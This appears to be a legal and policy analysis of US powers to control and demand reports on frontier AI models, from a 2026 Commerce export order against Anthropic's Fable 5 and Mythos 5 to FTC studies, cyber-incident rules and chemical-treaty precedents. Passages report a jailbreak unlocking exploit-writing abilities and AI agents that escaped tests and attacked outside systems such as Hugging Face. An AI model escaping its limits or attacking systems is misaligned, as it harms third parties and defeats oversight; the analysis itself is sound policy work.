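Claude Fable 5 is a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to a company statement quoted the next day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required the company to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Bloomberg, which had seen the letter, reported in an article carried by Business Standard that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil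 penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not stop Americans from using the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone late that night, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026).

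Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington and asked a judge to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026).

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under the ban. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

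Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* reports that Lutnick posted that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Yet no statute requires a developer to get approval for an AI model. Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing with a clause disclaiming any mandatory licence for new models.

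### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The administration was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon had told the government that it could make Fable 5 act with the abilities of Mythos, which can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. A foreign intelligence service would want those abilities. A senior official told Lawrence that Anthropic's reaction to the warning had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

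Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee a more formal account in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). The government has not published the evaluation.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow problem, and said the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a statutory process that was fair, transparent and based on technical facts.

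Outsiders can't settle the technical dispute without the evaluation. The government's case for acting quickly is still fair, since a working jailbreak can spread within days. Its case for acting only against Anthropic is harder to assess. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that some observers suspected the administration of targeting the company, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. If other models had the same weakness, Commerce either overlooked them or had another reason it did not give.

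Four members of the House, two from each party, raised this with Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they ask whether the ability that worried the department exists in other models, including ones that anyone can download. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, had earlier challenged the Biden administration's use of the Defense Production Act.

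### How an is-informed letter works

BIS can privately tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence by sending it an is-informed letter. The duty begins when the company receives the letter. Most export controls, by contrast, appear in public regulations that list items, destinations or buyers, and every exporter has to check them. According to Just Security, BIS has sent is-informed letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip equipment about customers in China, and has often followed them with a public rule.

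By sending a letter, BIS can act in a day, without having to reveal what it knows or give buyers time to stock up before a rule takes effect. But when a company receives a letter, its competitors' lawyers may not know, which makes it hard for anyone else to learn what BIS considers dangerous.

The two June powers came with conditions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the powers as 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which concerns new technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which concerns foreign military intelligence.

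| | 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) | Section 744.22(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security | Any item under the export regulations |
| What must come first | Identification of the technology through an interagency process, with a period for public comment | A finding of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach military intelligence |
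| Countries | No fixed list | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and certain others, such as Iran and North Korea |
| Notice to a single company | Allowed as an interim control | Allowed |

### Did the letter need an interagency review?

Kessler told the committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS doesn't necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters.

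He has a good case under section 744.22(b). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the bureau inform a company "individually by specific notice" and does not mention other departments.

His case is weaker under section 4817. That provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, lets the Secretary control only technology identified through the interagency process, which must include notice and comment. The words about informing a person of a licence requirement describe how he may impose a control, not how he may choose the technology. The government might answer that in 2018 BIS asked for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology. But a question about the whole field falls far short of identifying Fable 5, or even models with its abilities.

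So the order depended heavily on section 744.22(b), which is much better suited to a letter about a shipment to a Chinese army unit than to a worldwide ban. Under Lutnick's order, a dentist in Norway would have needed a licence to use Fable 5. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever the country or use, "without precedent". The government's best reply is that a spy can sign up under a false name in any country, so a ban covering only a few countries would be easy to evade.

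The licensing procedure did not suit a consumer product either. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, and the applicant must include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user. Anthropic could hardly have done that for millions of subscribers when it had no such information about them. Commerce ended the episode by dropping the licence requirement.

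### Is access to a model an export?

When someone abroad asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server and sends back an answer, but its weights stay on the server. Phillips-Robins (2026) argued in *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* that BIS therefore had no export to restrict.

BIS's past advice supports him. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that giving someone remote access to cloud software, without transferring the technology or source code, is not an export. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found them still on BIS's website in late June. Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

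The government could defend some parts of the order more easily than others. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, unless the person has a green card. Giving a foreign Anthropic engineer access to the weights is much closer to a traditional deemed export than giving a customer only the model's answers. The government could also argue that code for breaking into a computer is itself controlled technology, and that it is exported when a model's output goes overseas. But the controlled item would then be the code, whereas Lutnick's letter named the models.

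Commerce had another option that did not depend on calling access an export. The act also controls what Americans do for foreign military, security and intelligence services, and BIS added rules on support for military intelligence in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). Those rules could stop Anthropic from knowingly helping Russian military intelligence, even if no item crossed a border, but they could not support a ban on foreigners in general.

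### Published technology

The export regulations do not cover most technology and software that a company has made public without restricting further distribution (15 C.F.R. § 734.7). Model weights that a developer posts for anyone to download normally fall under this exemption, which limits what export law could do about open models, even dangerous ones.

Fable 5 was a harder case because Anthropic sold access to the public but kept the weights secret. The regulations treat some material as published if anyone may buy a subscription to it. A company could therefore argue that a subscriber who receives answers either has not received the model's technology, in which case there was no export, or has received technology that Anthropic was arguably publishing to anyone who paid. The government would probably reply that Anthropic's terms restrict what customers can do with the model, and that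 nobody can extract the whole model by asking questions. That reply is convincing about publication, but it further weakens the claim that providing answers exports the model.

Another exception in Section 4817 refers to the emergency powers statute's protection for "information or informational materials", such as books and films. Congress wrote that protection so that sanctions would not block the exchange of ideas. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answers qualify, at least when the answer is an essay rather than a software exploit. The argument seems untested, but a court would have to consider it before letting BIS regulate everything a model writes for foreigners.

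### An order without a hearing

Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect. The House letter asked whether the department had given the company the facts behind its concern and a chance to fix the problem, or had first asked it to pause voluntarily.

Congress exempted BIS's work under the export act from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. The exemption is in section 4821. ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, described the same arrangement under an earlier export law, which made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". Congress wanted presidents to be able to act quickly on trade with hostile countries, and it probably wasn't considering consumer software.

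A company has a right to a hearing before BIS imposes a civil penalty, but only after it has disobeyed. To get one, Anthropic would have had to keep Fable 5 available to foreigners and wait for BIS to accuse it of a violation. Few companies would risk prison for their executives to test a legal theory.

Despite the exemption, a judge can still consider whether an official has exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The major questions doctrine would strengthen such a claim. But Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed most of the reason for an injunction. The next letter could easily raise the same legal doubts.

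The exemption's one practical advantage is that BIS can issue a binding reporting rule without waiting months for comments. But it would also leave companies with fewer ways to challenge a bad rule.

### What BIS can make exporters tell it

The export act gives BIS strong information powers, which Lutnick did not use in his letter to Anthropic. To enforce the act, the Secretary may "require, inspect, and obtain books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to it (50 U.S.C. § 4820). BIS can subpoena documents and testimony, and if the recipient refuses, a court can order compliance and punish continued refusal as contempt. BIS can also inspect a site before granting a licence and check afterwards that a shipment went where the exporter claimed.

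BIS can use these powers only to enforce export controls. It could investigate whether a developer had sent weights to China, but it is not clear that it could ask every developer what it had trained that quarter, because a training run is not an export. The U.S. Code also directs BIS to keep reporting costs as low as effective enforcement and "useful trade statistics" allow, which suggests that Congress expected reports about trade.

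Companies also have to keep records of their exports. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be retained* (2021) lists contracts, correspondence, notes and financial records, among others. BIS can ask to see the records that its rules or a licence require. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Producing and inspecting records* says that it first encourages cooperation and uses a subpoena if that fails. These records could show who received access to a model's weights and when, but they need not include the size of the training run.

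Licence conditions could yield more information. Suppose BIS required licences for exporting weights, and an American developer wanted to give its researchers in London a copy of a new model. BIS could grant the licence on condition that the company report every quarter where the copies are, who can open them and how it protects them. It could also require the company to keep a log and admit inspectors. A treaty organisation would find all of this useful.

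But the condition has to relate to the export. BIS could sensibly ask how much computing power the developer used to train the exported model, since this helps show how capable the model is. If BIS also demanded a list of every cluster the company owned in the United States, the company could object that its cluster in Texas had nothing to do with its researchers in London. The company could also avoid the condition by not sending them the model.

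The confidentiality rules in export control law suit a treaty better than those in the Defense Production Act. BIS must normally withhold licensing and reporting information from the public, but the Secretary may release it if he determines that release is in the national interest. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act sets a narrower test, under which the President must find that withholding the information would harm the national defense. The export act's confidentiality clause also mentions information furnished in connection with a treaty. This shows that Congress expected BIS to handle such information, though it does not give BIS a new power to collect it.

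The June episode suggests a less formal way to get reports. Anthropic made commitments about future releases while two of its products were under a ban. According to S&P Global, Kessler later told Congress that BIS had "tools at our disposal" against developers that bypassed the voluntary testing framework. A developer that depends on foreign customers might well report its training runs to stay on good terms with BIS. However, the government would have to keep threatening to stop exports in order to get information it had no legal right to demand, and other countries could not rely on cooperation obtained this way.

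### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose an American company trains a very large model in Texas. Only US citizens work on it, and the company uses it for its own research and does not sell access. A treaty that required AI declarations would certainly cover the training run, but would export control law cover it?

The act covers exports, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers" within a foreign country. This company makes none of them. The act also covers certain activities of Americans anywhere, but the list in the U.S. Code does not include training a model for internal research. It covers activities related to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services.

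The export regulations apply to almost every item located in the United States, so the weights are already "subject to" them. This means only that the company might need a licence to export the weights. It creates no general duty to report that they exist. If BIS suspected a secret export and investigated, the company could show that no foreigner had access without telling BIS how large the model was.

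This case is unusual now, because the leading developers employ many foreigners and sell to customers around the world, so BIS would usually find some export to ask about. But other countries would most want a company to declare a powerful model that it keeps to itself. A company could also put itself in this position deliberately by restricting a sensitive project to citizens and green-card holders.

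The June order would have much less effect on a company that had prepared for it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have complied by blocking foreign nationals and keeping the models available to Americans.

### Regular reports on exported chips

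BIS collects regular reports under export law, including some on AI hardware. An interim final rule on advanced chips, in effect since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report with detailed product information, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026).

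The same rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go to a foreign data centre that rents a certain amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knew about the forbidden use. This gives foreign data centres a strong reason to answer questions even though they have no contract with the US government.

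The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. That is less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in the 2024 reporting proposal. BIS can evidently make export rules that reach quite small AI installations, provided they are abroad.

Reports on exported chips would be of little use for an American declaration, which would mainly cover clusters in the United States. They might be more useful for checking other countries' declarations. If a treaty partner left a large cluster off its list, American export records could show that somebody had shipped the chips to that country.

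Even this rule may exceed BIS's authority. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously told companies that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. A company could argue that BIS had taken the power before Congress granted it.

### The control on model weights

The Biden administration tried to control exports of AI models more directly. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips but also controlled the unpublished weights of advanced "closed-weight" models. The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the control to models with potential military as well as civilian uses and set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, the same as in Biden's order.

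This approach avoided several problems with the June letter. BIS stated publicly which weights it meant, and a copy of the weights that leaves the country is much easier to describe as an export than an answer to a question. BIS also told cloud providers to look for warning signs. For example, a provider training a model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company should ask whether the customer intended to export the model and apply for a licence if necessary (Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025)). BIS did not require providers to file regular reports on their customers' training runs.

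The control never had much effect. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). BIS did not formally rescind it until the November 2026 chip rule, which removed the entry for model weights from the control list (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, the regulations therefore still contained a control on model weights that his department had said it would not enforce.

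A future administration could write a similar control and would then receive licence applications with information about the models that companies wanted to send abroad. It would learn nothing from a company that kept its model weights in the United States.

### The proposal on foreign cloud customers

The Biden administration's other attempt was the rule on foreign cloud customers that Commerce proposed on 29 January 2024, as Executive Order 14110 had directed. It would have required cloud providers to check these customers' identities and report their large training runs. Each report would have been due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider learning about it.

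The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once the President has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets him require anyone to keep records of the transactions it covers and to report on them under oath (50 U.S.C. § 1702(a)(2)). This is a more direct way to obtain declarations than a licence condition, because a company can be required to report even if it does not want to export anything.

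But the transactions must involve a foreign interest, so the power would not cover the company in Texas. The emergency also ends after a year unless the President renews it. Presidents have renewed some emergencies for decades, but a treaty partner would have to trust each new President to do the same.

Commerce took comments on the cloud proposal until 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule, so cloud providers have no duty to file these reports. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but not the basis for the identity checks, which came from an order he had signed on the last full day of his first term.

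## The case for the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies with investigative powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, can order a company to report on its business without accusing it of anything, whether or not the company supplies the armed forces or exports a product. Congress gave the FTC this power in 1914, in section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, and it doesn't expire. The FTC has already used it twice on leading AI companies.

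The text of section 6(b) is well suited to requiring regular declarations. But the FTC would be collecting them for a purpose outside its usual work, and it could rarely share a company's secrets with anyone except another law enforcement agency.

### How a section 6(b) order works

Section 6(b) lets the FTC require "annual or special" reports, or written answers to specific questions, about a company's organization, business, conduct, practices and management (15 U.S.C. § 46(b)). It can send an order to one company or to a class of companies, and can require answers under oath.

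The FTC's orders of 28 October 2026 show the usual procedure. The commissioners voted 2–0 to order nine companies, in industries such as air travel and food delivery, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. Each company had 14 days to confer with FTC staff about the order and 45 days from service to answer it, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026).

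A company that objects can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the order, so the commissioners judge a complaint about their own decision. If the company still doesn't answer, the FTC can send it a notice of default, and after 30 more days the company owes a penalty for each day of delay (FTC, 2025). Inflation adjustments had raised that penalty to roughly $700 a day by 2025, which a large AI developer would hardly notice. As with a Defense Production Act survey, a court order would be the stronger deterrent. Anyone who wilfully makes a false statement in a required report risks up to three years in prison.

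The FTC may publish what it learns if that serves the public interest, except for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Its staff usually combine the answers into a report, which can take years, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

### The two studies of AI companies

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about investments and partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. They had 45 days to respond, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Launches Inquiry into Generative AI Investments and Partnerships* (2024). The study covered three partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic) involving more than $20 billion of investment in total.

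The staff report, FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), appeared a year later and warned that such partnerships could tie developers to one cloud provider, deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI, and reveal sensitive information. The public version is partly redacted and takes no position on whether anyone broke the law. The commissioners had to vote on its release, and Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, partly dissented.

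The orders covered five of the most important companies, including cloud providers that own large clusters, which is encouraging for a treaty. The FTC could have asked the same companies where their clusters were and what they were training. But it took a year to produce one study, and a year-old list of clusters would be of limited use to a verifier.

The second study began in September 2025 and concerned chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers. The FTC voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Anthropic and Microsoft did not receive orders. The FTC says it asked the companies, among other things, how they test for harmful effects before and after releasing a product. This question is close to the safety questions in the 2024 reporting proposal, but it covers only one kind of product.

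The FTC sent its orders to five companies in 2024, seven in 2025 and nine in October 2026. It may have stayed below ten because sending the same orders to ten or more companies would require approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. A national declaration might well need to cover more than nine companies. The FTC could seek approval, but it would then need the White House's permission to request the information.

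### The 2026 investigation uses another power

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported AI agents that escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

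The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior FTC official told ABC News the agency was looking into unfair or deceptive acts. This suggests that the probe was not a third study under section 6(b). The FTC's consumer protection staff investigate such acts using a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena under section 20 of the act.

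| | Section 6(b) order | Civil investigative demand |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To study a company or an industry, with or without a suspected violation | To investigate a possible violation |
| What the FTC can require | Written reports and answers | Documents, objects, written answers and testimony |
| Yearly reports | Expressly allowed | No provision for them |
| Use on AI companies | Studies of 2024 and 2025 | Investigation of 2026 |

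The FTC sent demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to a source quoted by Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. It sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to make senior executives testify. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

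If a company claimed in the requested marketing materials that its systems were safe while its own records showed otherwise, the FTC could call the claim deceptive. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to fit into consumer law because it happened during a test, not through a product that anyone had bought. The FTC would have to show that consumers were misled, or that they suffered or were likely to suffer substantial injury.

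The FTC does not appear to have filed a case since then, and the administration may now prefer a gentler approach. On 12 November, the Super Intelligence Force, to which Ferguson belongs, met at the White House. Officials there urged agencies to limit companies' liability over cyber incidents for the next 12 months so that AI companies would be more willing to report them, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. It is unclear whether the advice affects the FTC's investigation. At the same meeting, Emil Michael of the Pentagon described progress on national standards for reporting AI safety incidents, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

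Even a successful investigation would not lead to treaty declarations. A civil investigative demand has to describe the suspected violation, and a company does not deceive or injure consumers merely by training a large model. To get declarations, the FTC would have to use section 6(b) instead.

### Why the FTC might be able to do it

Courts have read section 6(b) broadly. *Morton Salt*, which set the lenient test for agency demands, involved this provision. The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and later demanded further reports to see whether they had obeyed. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and wrote that an agency may check on a company's conduct even out of "official curiosity".

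In the 1970s, the FTC also made several hundred of the largest American manufacturers file annual figures for each of their lines of business. Many sued, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the programme in 1978. The statute therefore does not restrict the FTC to the one-off orders it has sent recently, and the agency could probably order every owner of a cluster above a certain size to report annually.

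The FTC could justify collecting this information as part of its ordinary competition work. If a few companies own most of the computing power needed to train advanced AI, they may be able to keep competitors out. To study this, the FTC would need to know who owns the large clusters, how big they are and who rents them. These are more natural questions for a competition agency than whether a model can copy itself, and the answers would include much of what a treaty declaration of clusters would contain.

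Section 6(b) applies to most businesses, whether they develop models or only rent out computers. Exceptions include banks and common carriers, such as telephone companies in their traditional business. The section also excludes most universities and charities, because the act's definition of a corporation covers only organizations that operate for their own profit or that of their members. These gaps are small today because companies own nearly all the largest clusters.

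### Why it would still be a poor fit

A competition study would be lawful only if the FTC actually wanted to study competition. If it designed the questions for treaty verification, companies could challenge the study as a pretext, as they could a survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The FTC would also have little reason to ask for details that matter only to verifiers, such as the planned start of a training run.

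The line-of-business programme is a precedent, but it met resistance. After the companies lost in court, Congress barred the FTC from giving any other federal agency data that could identify a company in the programme, and allowed it to use the reports only for statistics. These restrictions are still in the statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile. They don't apply to other reports, but the FTC could expect a similar fight if it began to collect sensitive figures from the AI industry every year.

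Checking the answers would be difficult too. The FTC can demand a company's documents and question its executives, which may be enough to expose a false report. But the act gives it no general power to enter a data centre and count the chips.

The limits on sharing are probably the most serious problem. The FTC can give confidential information to federal and state law enforcement agencies that agree to protect it and to use it only for law enforcement, which is not why the State Department would want a list of clusters. Under a 2006 law, the FTC can also help foreign law enforcement agencies, which are defined to include some multinational organisations, so a treaty body with investigative powers might qualify. But that law covers consumer protection matters such as fraud and deception, and a separate law covers antitrust. Neither was written for arms control or AI safety, so the FTC would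 normally need each company's consent to send its report abroad.

Lastly, although the FTC's power to order reports is permanent, a new majority of commissioners could decide that it had learned enough about computing clusters and stop issuing orders.

### The Energy Department

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Energy Department can subpoena documents and testimony to help it carry out its nuclear duties (42 U.S.C. § 2201(c)). It also controls information about nuclear weapon design, which it treats as secret even when a private company produces it. If tests suggested that a model could give its users a workable weapon design, the department could demand the results and ask how the developer had trained the model. A demand about a model that mainly writes software would be much harder to justify. The subpoena power is useful for investigating one dangerous model, but a company with no nuclear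 connection would have nothing to report regularly.

The department has a less obvious power through the Energy Information Administration, its statistics agency. A 1974 law lets the agency require "periodic reports" from major consumers of energy (15 U.S.C. § 772), and few businesses use more electricity than a large data centre. Regular figures for each site could help reveal an undeclared cluster, but they would not show whether the machines were training a model or answering customers' questions. The agency also met resistance in early 2024, when it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. The miners sued over its use of an emergency procedure to approve the survey, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers.

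### Cyber incident reporting

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 comes closer to a standing duty to report. Under the rule that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is preparing, companies in 16 sectors would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA can subpoena a company it believes has failed to report. The rule would apply to about 316,000 organisations by CISA's estimate, but it is not yet in force because CISA sent the final version to the White House for review only on 1 October 2026 (Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026)). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that it will take effect in early 2027.

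AI is not one of the 16 sectors, although a report in August called for the government to add it (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Many AI companies would probably have to report anyway, as part of the information technology sector. CISA could then learn about the theft of a model's weights or a break-in at a cluster, but not about a training run that went according to plan, because the rule doesn't require companies to report ordinary business.

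The duty may not cover the AI incidents that worried the government in 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) distinguishes these from ordinary cyber incidents in its account of the voluntary practices that CAISI and two other agencies published in October. In an ordinary incident, the company's system is the target, but when an AI agent escapes its limits, the system is the source. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim might have to report, but the agents' developer might not, unless the agents had also seriously damaged the developer's own systems.

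### Conditions in federal contracts

The government can also write a reporting duty into its contracts. The Pentagon already requires certain defense contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. A similar clause could require an AI supplier to declare its clusters and large training runs every quarter, admit auditors, and consent in advance to the government sharing the reports with a treaty organisation. A contractor that lied to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, a stronger deterrent than the FTC's daily penalty.

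But the clause must relate to the purchase. In 2022, a federal appeals court found that President Biden had probably exceeded his procurement powers when he required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. An agency that buys a chatbot can reasonably ask how the developer tested it, but a demand for details of every other model the developer is training would invite the same objection. The duty to report would also end with the contract, and a company that considered its next training run too sensitive to declare could decline to bid.

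## How Congress compelled chemical and nuclear declarations

American chemical plants already file declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and civil nuclear sites file them under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Congress passed a statute to require each set of declarations, so the government didn't have to rely on extending an older power, as it would if it used section 705 or section 6(b) for AI reporting. BIS collects reports under both laws.

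These laws are the best evidence for the view that only a dedicated statute can produce reliable AI declarations. The United States also took so long to put the chemical law into effect that it was in breach of the treaty for more than two years.

### Three years to the first chemical declarations

Many chemicals that can go into weapons also go into pesticides, ink and medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires each member country to declare civilian plants that handle such chemicals in large quantities, and to admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The United States ratified the convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. The first US industry declarations were due to the OPCW by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*.

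The Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no statute yet required companies to report. The Senate passed an implementing bill in May 1997. The House then attached the text to a bill on sanctions against suppliers of Iran's missile programme, and President Clinton vetoed the package in June 1998 because of the sanctions. Congress then put the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* into a large spending law, which Clinton signed on 21 October, almost 18 months after ratification.

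The Act named the State Department as the national authority but left the President to decide which agencies would write the regulations. The decision took another eight months, largely because State and Commerce were fighting over their roles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Signs Order for CWC Implementation*. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 13128*, signed on 25 June 1999, assigned Commerce to write the reporting rules and obtain inspection warrants, but required State's approval before Commerce could issue the rules.

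The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, renamed BIS in 2002, proposed its rules in July 1999, and 18 respondents commented. The bureau's final *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) took effect on 30 December and gave companies until 30 March 2000 to file. The United States sent its first industry declarations to the OPCW that spring.

About half of the three-year delay came after Congress had acted, so a treaty partner would probably still have to wait for American AI declarations after Congress voted. An administration could avoid much of that later delay by choosing the agencies and drafting the regulations while Congress was still considering the bill.

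Because of the delay, the OPCW moved some of the inspections it had planned in the United States for 1999 to other countries, and other members resented this. By May 2000, the OPCW had inspected more than 300 industrial sites abroad, including some owned by subsidiaries of American companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000).

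The episode is some evidence against relying on voluntary reporting. The main chemical trade association had lobbied for the treaty, so the industry was fairly willing, yet the government submitted no industry declaration until it had a law and regulations. In a 2002 speech, Goldman, a Commerce Department official, called the treaty's requirement that members pass penal legislation "paramount".

### One plant's declaration

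Suppose a plant in Louisiana makes 500 tonnes of phosgene a year for plastics. Armies used phosgene as a weapon in the First World War, but industry also uses it in large quantities, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lists it in Schedule 3, the least restrictive of its three lists. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year has to declare it.

1. Early each year, the company reports the previous year's production to BIS. In the autumn it files a second declaration, on what it expects to produce the following year. If its plans then change in certain ways, it has to file an update.

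2. BIS checks the figures and adds them to those from other plants to calculate national totals. It sends the results to the State Department.

3. The State Department reviews the declaration and sends it to the OPCW, including the data on the Louisiana plant. For a company that only trades in such chemicals, the OPCW receives no company figures, only the national totals for imports and exports.

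4. The OPCW may choose the plant for a routine inspection. For Schedule 3 plants it chooses at random, with some weight given to geography and to what it knows about each site. The State Department must notify the owner in writing within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible afterwards.

5. BIS officials and an FBI agent accompany the inspectors. The plant's staff give a briefing, and the inspectors then compare the records and equipment with the declaration. They also check that the plant isn't making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, a group that includes nerve agents.

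By February 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had sent the OPCW about 7,400 declarations and amendments and hosted 67 inspections, according to the bureau's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). An inspection cost the inspected company about $24,000 on average, less than half of what BIS had predicted. BIS (2008) said that no company had reported losing confidential business information. These are the agency's own accounts of its work, but they suggest that compulsory declarations can become routine.

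### Penalties and confidentiality

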